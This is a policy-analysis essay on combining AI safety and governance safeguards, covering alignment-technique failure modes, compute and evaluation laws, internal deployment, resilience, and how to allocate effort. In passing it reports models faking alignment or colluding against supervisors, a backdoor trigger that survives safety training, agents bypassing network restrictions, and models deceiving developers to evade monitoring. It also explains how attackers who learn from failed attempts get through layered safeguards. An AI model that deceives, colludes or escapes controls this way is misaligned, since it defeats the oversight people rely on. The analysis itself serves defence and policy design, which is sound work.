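|---|---|---|
| Filters on a model's answers and DNA screening | A novice makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help | In parallel |
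| Alignment training and monitoring in use | A company's own model misbehaves | In parallel |
| Compute cap and research restrictions | A developer reaches a forbidden capability | In series |
| Evaluation and authority to block a release | A company releases a dangerous model | In series |
| Chip inspections and limits on research compute | A company secretly exceeds its research limit | In series |
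| Alignment research and outside checks on AI companies' power | A model escapes control, or its owners seize power | They cover different harms |

How safeguards combine depends on the harm. A compute cap and DNA screening work in parallel against someone who wants a large new model to help make a weapon, because either one could stop them. Only the screening helps against someone with a small specialised model.

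Two limits that must both hold can also form one layer of a larger defence. If there is an 81% probability that both hold, that layer fails 19% of the time. If an independent resilience measure prevents half the resulting disasters, the overall failure rate falls to 9.5%.

Measures that cover different harms don't back each other up, but it can still make sense to diversify across them. Suppose two unrelated dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, and each measure halves the chance of one of them. If a government directs two measures at the first danger, the chance that at least one danger occurs is about 12%. If it directs one measure at each, that chance is just under 10%.

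*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) finds this kind of uneven coverage in measures for open models. It compares controls on hardware, software safeguards, institutional rules and legal liability against five threats, including the removal of safety training and the evasion of sanctions. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about misuse by people with no commercial interest. Hardware controls can restrict how a model runs but don't make anyone accountable for it.

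### Dung and Mai's test of alignment techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the main techniques for aligning AI have the same weaknesses. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together, which is no safer than using one.

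They examine seven techniques. Three are close to how companies train models now:

- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- In AI feedback, another model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

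The other four depart further from current practice:

- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses it.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.
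- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai then list seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Their table gives these results.

| Failure mode | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
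| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude against their supervisors | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
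| Checking a task is hardly easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| What a model learns from alignment training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques closest to current practice share almost all their weaknesses, so using them together may add little protection. For example, in an experiment by Hubinger and others that Dung and Mai cite, three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

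Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. According to the table, dangerous generalisation is the only weakness that clearly affects both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a frontier model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from standard methods but may be too expensive for companies in a race, so Dung and Mai suggest that governments fund such work. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses, as the fourth safeguard example suggests.

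Dung and Mai reached these judgements mainly by reasoning about each technique, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table don't always agree. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table doesn't indicate how likely a failure is, or whether two exposed techniques would fail at the same time. It is therefore useful for finding possible common causes of failure, but it doesn't contain enough information to calculate a joint failure rate.

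### Common causes among governance levers

The same method works for governance levers. Two of Dung and Mai's failure modes apply beyond training techniques, since a race makes companies less willing to pay for safety and a sudden jump in capability can outpace regulators as easily as researchers. A major government losing interest is a plausible third common cause of failure. The entries in this table are informal judgements too.

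| Lever | Race between companies | The US or Chinese government loses interest | Sudden jump in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute restrictions | Weakened by lobbying and evasion | Probably defeated | Defeated if the jump comes from better methods |
| Evaluations | Weakened by short, restricted access | Weakened where testers need public money or legal powers | Defeated if the jump comes between tests |
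| Company governance | Weakened, perhaps defeated | Partly survives as company policy | Weakened, because safeguards suit earlier models |
| Technical safety research | Weakened as compute goes to capabilities | Mostly survives | Defeated if methods don't work on stronger models |
| Societal resilience | Little affected | Weakened in that country | Weakened against new kinds of attack |

The AI race has probably already weakened two safeguards, by contributing to Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause and to cuts in the time outside testers get with new models.

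A common cause can make it much more likely that all safeguards fail together, even if it doesn't defeat any of them outright. If a race raises the failure rate of three safeguards from 20% to 50% each, the chance that all three fail rises from 0.8% to 12.5%, even if they otherwise fail independently. Estimates of a portfolio's value should therefore use the failure rates that apply during a race.

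Some safeguards look so different that their shared dependence on one government is easy to overlook. The US federal government controls exports of American chips, and Goemans and colleagues note that its AI Action Plan also requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers with strong screening. A single administration could relax both policies. Laws in other countries and suppliers' voluntary screening would still provide some protection.

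AISI saw a jump in AI hacking ability on its hardest test network. A similar jump in a more dangerous ability could make a company's tests, safeguards and safety research out of date at the same time. Resilience has the fewest serious weaknesses in the table, which is a good reason to include it, but it helps least where recovery is impossible.

Weaknesses can also build up in several companies at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) compares this to the financial system before the 2008 crisis and proposes adopting the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced afterward. A stress test for AI governance might check which safeguards would still work a month after a rival released a much stronger model, or after a new president cancelled the relevant orders.

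### What if an adversary looks for the holes?

In Reason's model, the holes in each layer open and close at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that this emphasizes chance rather than deliberate action. A criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned model would search for a way through every layer, and would need to find only one. Critics can reasonably object that multiplying the layers' failure rates makes no sense against such an adversary.

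Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past models' safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result.

Several safeguards add less protection when an attacker can learn from failed attempts. Suppose three layers each independently let through 20% of attempts. An attacker who has to pass all three at once needs 125 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped them and reuse what worked on the earlier ones needs about five attempts per layer, or 15 in all.

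In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) explains that nuclear security depends on detecting and delaying attackers as well as defeating them. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and cut off the attacker's access. With one layer, the attacker still gets through 71% of the time. With three layers, the attacker's chance of success falls to 36% if they can work through the layers one by one, and to 7% if they must pass all three at once. Extra layers therefore reduce risk much more when defenders are watching for blocked attempts and when a blocked attempt doesn't reveal which layer stopped it.

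This reply doesn't cover open models. People who have downloaded a model can attack its safeguards on their own computers as often as they like without anyone noticing. DNA screening doesn't have this problem, because the attacker has to place an order with a company that can report it.

Bunn also recommends mock attacks, which can reveal paths the designers missed, and a clear statement of which attackers the defence must withstand. A force that reliably stops three attackers may be useless against ten. Similarly, layers that stop a novice from making a weapon may do little against a state laboratory but are still valuable if novices are far more numerous.

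More guards can even make a site less secure. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that each new guard might be a traitor, that guards may work less hard when they rely on one another, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Combined effectiveness is highest with two guards, at 84%, and six guards are useless. Bunn replied that a proportional loss is more plausible. If each extra guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly.

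No public data showed which model was closer to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated the problem and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. AI companies face a similar risk if their internal reviewers assume outside evaluators will catch a problem, while the evaluators assume the reviewers already have.

The objection is strongest when the adversary is an AI more capable than the people and systems monitoring it. Filters, monitors and human reviewers might all fail against it for the same reason, however many there are. Layers that don't depend on outwitting it, such as cutting off its network access or delaying its training, are the most likely to help. OpenAI's agents have already bypassed network restrictions, which strengthens the case for delay.

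## How do portfolio proposals and laws combine the levers?

For most advanced AI safeguards, the developer tests a model before release and uses the results to decide how tightly to restrict it. Goemans and colleagues, who make the fullest recent case for a broader portfolio, call this model-level governance. It works as long as the developer can discover what people will be able to do with the model and block the dangerous uses in time. Goemans and colleagues think this is becoming harder because a growing share of capability comes from what people add to a model after testing.

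### What people add to a finished model

Users can get better results from a model by using more compute when they run it. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Filters on closed models protect the public only while open models are clearly weaker, because a criminal who can make up the difference by paying for longer runs doesn't need to defeat the filters.

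People also build systems that give models tools, detailed instructions and other AIs to work with. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who would have to fix it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for espionage. Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, anyone can copy the design of such a system once someone publishes it.

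Restricted assets may matter even more. A government could combine a model with military hardware or with classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Developers and ordinary outside testers don't have these assets, so they can't test the combination. The danger is limited because few organisations hold them, but most of those organisations are governments, which would also be the regulators under many proposals.

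Portfolios may later add other measures. A model that kept learning after release could lose its safety training after passing every test. If most companies relied on the same model, one subtle flaw could cause failures in all of them at once.

### Governing systems, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues would keep testing models. Testers would estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, since nobody can establish the most it could ever do. Developers would retest released models when outsiders discovered new techniques, and would try to forecast future gains in capability. Forecasting looks most promising for gains from inference, where performance rises fairly predictably with compute, and least promising for gains from restricted assets, where outsiders can't measure the present gain.

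They would then add rules for those who work with the model after its developer has finished. System governance applies to firms that build products on top of a model. Most of these products, such as language-learning apps, need no special rules. But if a coding agent is far more capable than the model inside it, its maker understands it best and could run its own tests and add safeguards. In practice, it is hard to find the few firms that need such rules among thousands of others.

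Under entity governance, or company governance, a company might require a new review before it let a model reason for much longer than it did in testing. Agent governance limits what AI agents may access, gives them identifiers so people can trace an action to whoever is responsible, and sets rules for how agents communicate. It is meant to address failures that no test of a single model would reveal, such as collusion between agents.

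Cloud governance, a compute lever applied to inference, makes the firms that rent out computing power responsible for noticing misuse. A cloud provider could verify its customers' identities, scan some of their work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual computing patterns. These methods all raise legal and privacy problems, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that scanning on the necessary scale would be commercially viable. They think the methods are most promising in combination.

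Requiring two signs of misuse before investigating a customer can make the work manageable, but it misses more of the dangerous customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are trying to build a weapon. A scanner that flags 90% of misuse and 1% of innocent work would flag nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent customers. Now suppose staff investigate only flagged customers who also show a spike in computing, and that this second sign independently picks out 70% of misuse and 1% of innocent work. They would investigate only about 100 innocent customers, but they would find only about six of the ten dangerous ones.

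Societal resilience is for whatever gets past all these layers.

One of the two objections Goemans and colleagues answer is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since Big Sleep and other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They accept this, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only frontier models set the maximum. This is a good answer for misuse, where the danger depends on how many people can do harm. It is weaker for loss of control, where the most capable model may well be the most dangerous, and testing and restricting that model remains the obvious place to start.

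Critics may also say that the extra layers are premature, and that a patchwork of unfinished rules would waste scarce staff. Goemans and colleagues don't claim that all the layers are ready, but they reply that a government that waits until model testing has visibly failed will have nothing to replace it with. This argument justifies research and preparation more than new duties now, and most of what they ask for is research, including better measurement of the gains from inference, systems and assets.

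Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and system governance would move some responsibility from companies like theirs to the firms that build on their models. But cloud governance would put new burdens on Google's cloud business, so the proposal doesn't simply shift burdens to others.

### Layers inside one company

Most of these layers take effect once people outside the developer can use a model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, deal with models that a company uses itself, possibly for their entire working lives. Most of the authors were at Apollo Research, the testing organisation. They worry that a company might unknowingly hand its AI research to a model that was secretly pursuing its own goals, or that it might gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. They recommend five layers:

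- The company extends its safety policy to internal use and tests models for hidden goals before staff start using them.
- It decides who may use its most advanced models and under what conditions, with wider access only for those who need it.
- An oversight board and a dedicated team supervise internal use and enforce the rules, through technical monitoring and human review.
- The company tells cleared staff and government agencies what its models can do, how it tested them and what safeguards it applies.
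- It prepares emergency plans with governments for threats that get past everything else.

Stix and colleagues call this a "Swiss cheese-style" defence, but the company runs most of the layers. Managers determined to win a race could weaken the tests, the access rules and the oversight team together, as they could under the White House Accord. Sharing information with government is therefore the most valuable layer, because it gives someone outside the company a reason and an opportunity to object. Stix and colleagues suggest governments could offer energy supplies and better security in return for the information.

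The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also favours combining safeguards. The previous year's edition described four layers, but two of them, filters and monitoring after release, do nothing about a version that only employees can use, so the company-level measures are needed as well. Goemans and colleagues spread responsibility most widely, across developers, product makers, cloud providers and public bodies, which makes it less likely that one organisation's bad decision defeats every layer.

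Some laws may already apply to internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that most rules on "deploying" AI could cover use within a company. A few explicitly cover it.

### Compute as a first filter

The European Union's AI Act shows how a law can use compute to trigger other levers. Once a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its data centres against attack. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15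 million, whichever is higher.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California made the best-known criticism of such thresholds in September 2024, when he vetoed a state bill called SB 1047. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for use in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He also made the overconfidence claim, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

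Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that the threshold is only a first filter to decide which developers must run tests. Compute suits this purpose because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and because small firms and universities whose runs fall below the threshold avoid the extra duties. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $6 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $56 million.

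This addresses the complaint about burdening harmless models, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not be tested. The gap is real, since DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was well below the European threshold.

The AI Act can cover models below its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in two ways. The Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller general-purpose model because of its capabilities or the number of people who use it. The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, whatever the size of the model, which meets much of Newsom's objection. However, legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). For now, the Act's compute-based duties apply without most of its use-based ones.

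Even the complete Act would leave a gap in biology that DNA screening would have to fill. A model like AlphaFold 2 isn't general-purpose, so the Commission couldn't designate it. Protein design isn't on the list of high-risk uses either, and the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

A law could also base its coverage on the company. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, tied coverage to spending on AI research and development (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under such a rule, a company that trained its models more efficiently would still be covered unless it also cut its research budget. But the rule would miss a small group that fine-tuned someone else's open model for a dangerous purpose.

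### State laws that rely on disclosure

After the dispute over SB 1047, state legislators shifted their emphasis from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks.

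California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, still uses a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

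New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that reportable incidents under both laws include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Officials could therefore learn of a loss-of-control problem before it does much damage.

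The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower, because the deaths, injuries or losses must come from a single incident. California sets the threshold for losses at $1 billion. A thousand separate cyberattacks costing $1 million each would do as much damage, but a company's published plan wouldn't have to address them.

SB 53 makes company governance promises legally binding, since the attorney general can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published plan. But the company writes the plan and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026 but did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The penalties are also light, at no more than $1 million per violation, whereas a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the European Act.

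Much therefore depends on what officials do with the information they receive. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate passed this provision in July as part of an economic development bill. The House version omits it, and the bill dies if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January. Packaging has tied the testing requirement to a popular bill, but has also made the requirement easy for negotiators to drop.

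### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act, which sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

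| Measure | Main levers | Does it bind? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A compute threshold triggers evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Yes | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | A compute threshold triggers published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A compute threshold triggers published safety plans and incident reports | From January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
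| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent organisations; power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent organisations; a licence before release | Not law | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; safety standards; liability; possible limits on capability growth | Discussion draft | Commerce Department |

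The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full portfolio. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, which covers the danger that concerns Stix and colleagues. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. Compute is the most obvious input, so the draft could support a cap on research compute like the one Larsen and Dean propose. Hashim and colleagues think the draft would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

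The bills differ over who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another blueprint, warns that a testing requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach. An advantage of private evaluators is that one administration can't dismiss them all, but they may hesitate to offend the companies they assess, particularly if those companies choose them.

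Liability would add a layer to the SAFE AI Act with different weaknesses from testing. A developer would be liable for unintended actions its models took against third parties, even if no evaluator had foreseen the danger. The developer, which knows its models best, would then have a reason to look for problems beyond those it was ordered to find. But the threat of liability weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and no court could compensate the victims of an extreme catastrophe.

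All three proposals also depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which already administers the export controls on chips. If a Commerce Secretary wanted American companies to race ahead, chip controls, testing and the power to block a model could all weaken at once. State laws would be the main backup, so the decision not to override them matters more than it may seem.

The SAFE AI Act's most serious fault is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that period. Testing rules drafted for today's models would first apply to very different ones. Until Congress acts, the federal government relies largely on the Accord and informal pressure. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given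 frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Is resilience the neglected lever?

The main provisions of all these laws and bills concern testing and the conduct of AI companies, and leave preparation for successful attacks almost entirely to other policies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, hospitals, banks and software makers have time to prepare.

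The absence of resilience from AI laws is only weak evidence that governments neglect it, since health ministries and cybersecurity agencies have their own laws and budgets. Some AI bodies have also begun work on it. Goemans and colleagues mention a programme at the UK's AI Security Institute that studies how people use AI in practice, to understand dangers such as financial instability caused by autonomous agents. Building the capacity to absorb such dangers would take much more than this research.

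The main counterargument comes from Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, whose draft treaty rests partly on the expectation that at least one new weapon will have no defence. The argument gets stronger as the number of new technologies grows. If society has an independent 90% chance of finding a good defence against each new dangerous technology, it has a 73% chance of being able to defend against all of them when there are three, and a 35% chance when there are ten.

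However, a weapon with no defence against it causes a catastrophe only if someone builds and uses it. Filters, DNA screening and control of materials can make that less likely, even when nothing could limit the damage afterwards. Scher and colleagues' argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on recovery than to prevention outside AI development. It is strongest when the threat is a superintelligent AI acting on its own, because the AI could look for a weapon people had not prepared for.

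Much of the disagreement is about time. Hospitals can set up offline backups within months, but new vaccines and secure software take years, and someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years will doubt that these slower measures can be ready. They still have good reason to fund the quicker ones, which would save lives in the smaller attacks that are already happening. Scher and colleagues, however, reject the idea that resilience would make it safe to let the largest training runs continue.

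## When is it better to concentrate effort on one lever?

Portfolios such as the SAFE AI Act rely on officials having enough money, staff and political support for every part. If they don't, spreading what they have could leave every lever too weak to work. Whether this happens depends on how much a little effort on a lever achieves and how much further effort adds.

### Two units of effort, two levers

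Suppose a government has two units of effort, where a unit might be a year's work by its best negotiators and engineers. It can spend them on two levers. Exactly one lever will turn out to work, each is equally likely to be that one, and nobody can tell which in advance. With x units behind it, the lever that works prevents a catastrophe with probability

1 − e^(−x),

where e is about 2.72. One unit gives a 63% chance of success and two units give 86%.

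If the government splits its effort, it is sure to have one unit behind the right lever, so its chance of success is 63%. If it puts both units behind one lever, it has a 50% chance of choosing the right one and then an 86% chance of success, or 43% overall. Splitting is better here because the first unit behind the right lever raises the chance of success far more than the second does.

Now suppose that the right lever succeeds 90% of the time with two units and never with less. Splitting the units then has no chance of success, while concentrating them on one lever has a 45% chance.

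| How success depends on effort | Two units, split | Two units, one lever | Four units, split | Four units, one lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns: 1 − e^(−x) | 63% | 43% | 86% | 49% |
| Proportional returns: 20 points per unit | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Threshold: 90% from two units, otherwise nothing | 0% | 45% | 90% | 45% |

A threshold favours concentration only when the government has too few resources to reach it on both levers. With four units, it would have enough for both.

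The government may also consider one lever more promising. With two units and diminishing returns, it should put both units into that lever only if it is at least 88% sure that lever is the one that works. If it is 70% sure, the best split is about 1.4 units for that lever and 0.6 for the other.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) similarly finds that the size of the budget matters. It models a company that can take extra compute for safety research from its customers or from capabilities research. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company changes nothing. Taking compute only from customers, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of their services during the dangerous period. The best rule Gan tested that could draw on both sources did less than one percentage point better. Each further cut hurts customers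 more, so with a larger budget, slowing capabilities research too does less harm than taking all the compute from customers.

However, effort can easily be concentrated on the wrong source. Capabilities research is the cheaper source to cut if it uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. Gan cites one frontier laboratory whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

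### Why investors diversify

The advice to diversify is most familiar from investing, where the reason for it is different. Markowitz (1952) showed in *Portfolio Selection* that an investor who cares only about expected return never needs to diversify, because buying the single share with the highest expected return is always at least as good. Diversification helps investors who also dislike large swings, since gains on some shares partly offset losses on others.

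Shares tend to rise and fall together, which limits this benefit. Markowitz gave the example of sixty railway shares, which are less well diversified than a mix of railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he called the limit the "law of the average covariance". Suppose each share's yearly return has a standard deviation, or typical swing, of 20% and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Holding ten shares in equal amounts reduces the swing to 12.2% and holding sixty reduces it to 11.2%, but no number of shares gets it below about 11%. Adding safeguards also has a limited benefit when they share a cause of failure.

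The comparison with investing fails when the aim is to prevent a single catastrophe. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the government has no variation to reduce and only the probability matters. If returns are proportional to effort, as a small investor's are to money, splitting effort between equally promising levers doesn't change that probability. A government that thought one lever slightly better should then put all its effort into it. Diminishing returns are a good reason to diversify against a catastrophe, but wanting steady returns is not. Steadiness has some value against frequent, smaller harms. Hospitals, for example, cope better with a few cyberattacks every year than with none for nine years and dozens in the tenth.

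Markowitz also assumed that a share's return doesn't depend on what else the investor owns, but AI levers affect one another. A voluntary pledge may reduce support for a binding cap, and a compute cap lasts longer if governments also restrict research.

Investors can also sell one share and buy another within seconds, whereas a government whose treaty collapses can't turn its negotiators into laboratory auditors or acquire five years of vaccine research that same day. This is a reason to start slow levers early, even on a small scale. It also means that more is lost on a lever that turns out to be useless, because the staff and funding put into it can't easily be moved to another.

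Investors can estimate returns and correlations from decades of prices, but no such record exists for AI governance. A government could still sensibly fund three levers instead of one, but any formula that assigned 37% of its budget to evaluations would be falsely precise.

Markowitz allowed for an exception to diversification, in which one security has such a high return and such low risk that it beats every mixture. Supporters of a worldwide halt believe that a halt is roughly like that security.

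### Which levers need a critical mass?

The halt is also the clearest example of a lever that achieves little until it covers nearly every developer, because any left out would catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and one owner controls every chip that inspectors miss. If inspectors find 90% of the chips, the owner could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the rest in a little over a day. The run would take about 12 days if inspectors find 99% and about three years if they find 99.99%, so almost all the protection comes from finding the last 1%.

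Legislation has thresholds too. A bill with 49% of the votes fails, so a campaign that could get one bill passed might pass none if it divided its effort among three.

Other levers are useful at any scale. One hospital's offline backups protect its own patients even if no other hospital has any. Evaluations have diminishing returns, since the first few tests of a model's hacking ability probably reveal more than the fiftieth. With DNA screening, by contrast, the last few suppliers to adopt it could matter most, because a criminal can order from any supplier that doesn't screen.

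Portfolio supporters can reply that even a halt is less all-or-nothing than this suggests. MIRI's own proposal has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building between governments. MIRI also accepts that a pause of only five years might reduce the risk substantially, although it might not be enough.

They can also object that nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose that in the example with a threshold at two units, the threshold were instead equally likely to be at two or three. A government with two units would then have only a 22.5% chance of success if it concentrated them on one lever. That is still better than splitting them between two levers that both have thresholds, but worse than putting them into levers with diminishing returns. A failed attempt can also do damage. Forethought, for example, warns about the chips that would be left over if Plan A collapsed.

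Political support largely determines which thresholds are within reach. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political support they need. Strong international cooperation could provide about ten years for safety work. The US government acting alone might secure one to three years, and a leading company could use its lead of two to nine months. With hardly any support, a small team inside a company would have to do what it could with limited compute. Someone who prepares only for international cooperation will have little to offer in the other situations, which is the best argument for keeping several plans ready even if one is clearly preferable.

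### One demand and one rule

Campaigners have limited access to politicians, and some want to use it all on one request. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. A page on its website, *Keep the Coalition Large*, argues for a campaign against superintelligence alone. People who disagree about AI art, military drones or self-driving cars could all support a ban on superintelligence, but they would leave a campaign that required them to agree on everything. If 70% of people supported a ban and each of three extra demands drove away a fifth of the remaining supporters, support would fall to 36%.

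The page compares this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other a terrible threat. They still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

This is a strong case for one goal, but one goal may require several levers, as it does in MIRI's draft treaty. The issues the page would exclude have little to do with superintelligence, whereas protection for whistleblowers would help to enforce a ban. Adding demands may also reduce support by less than the multiplication suggests. In the laboratory experiment on policy packages, support for a package equalled the average support for its parts.

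There is little evidence that a single message works better. ControlAI, a campaign group, tells politicians directly about extinction risks from superintelligence. *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, a post by the originator of that plan, argues that most politicians have never heard of these risks and that other groups wrongly worry about seeming too extreme. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British representatives, and the House of Lords held two relevant debates in January. But a critic replying to the post did not accept the signatures of 35 members of Parliament as good evidence that the approach worked. The briefings show that politicians will listen, but not that ControlAI would have achieved less by also asking for, say, independent audits.

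A narrow demand can also be too modest. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to promise that a quarter of their compute will go to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on it. ptd admits that the demand is far too weak but considers it achievable and hopes it will set a precedent for stricter ones.

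The AI Futures Project's model projects that AI will surpass top human experts in almost everything at an index score of about 210. Five points on the index used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, companies could wait until less than four months before AI reaches that level and still keep the promise in full.

Simple rules have a clearer advantage in enforcement. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest rule and choosing either minimum compute shares or a limit on the models companies use for AI research, not both. It thinks harsh penalties and interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a minimum compute share for customers. An unconditional limit is also simpler to enforce than IFP's proposed conditional pacing, which needs measurements that everyone trusts.

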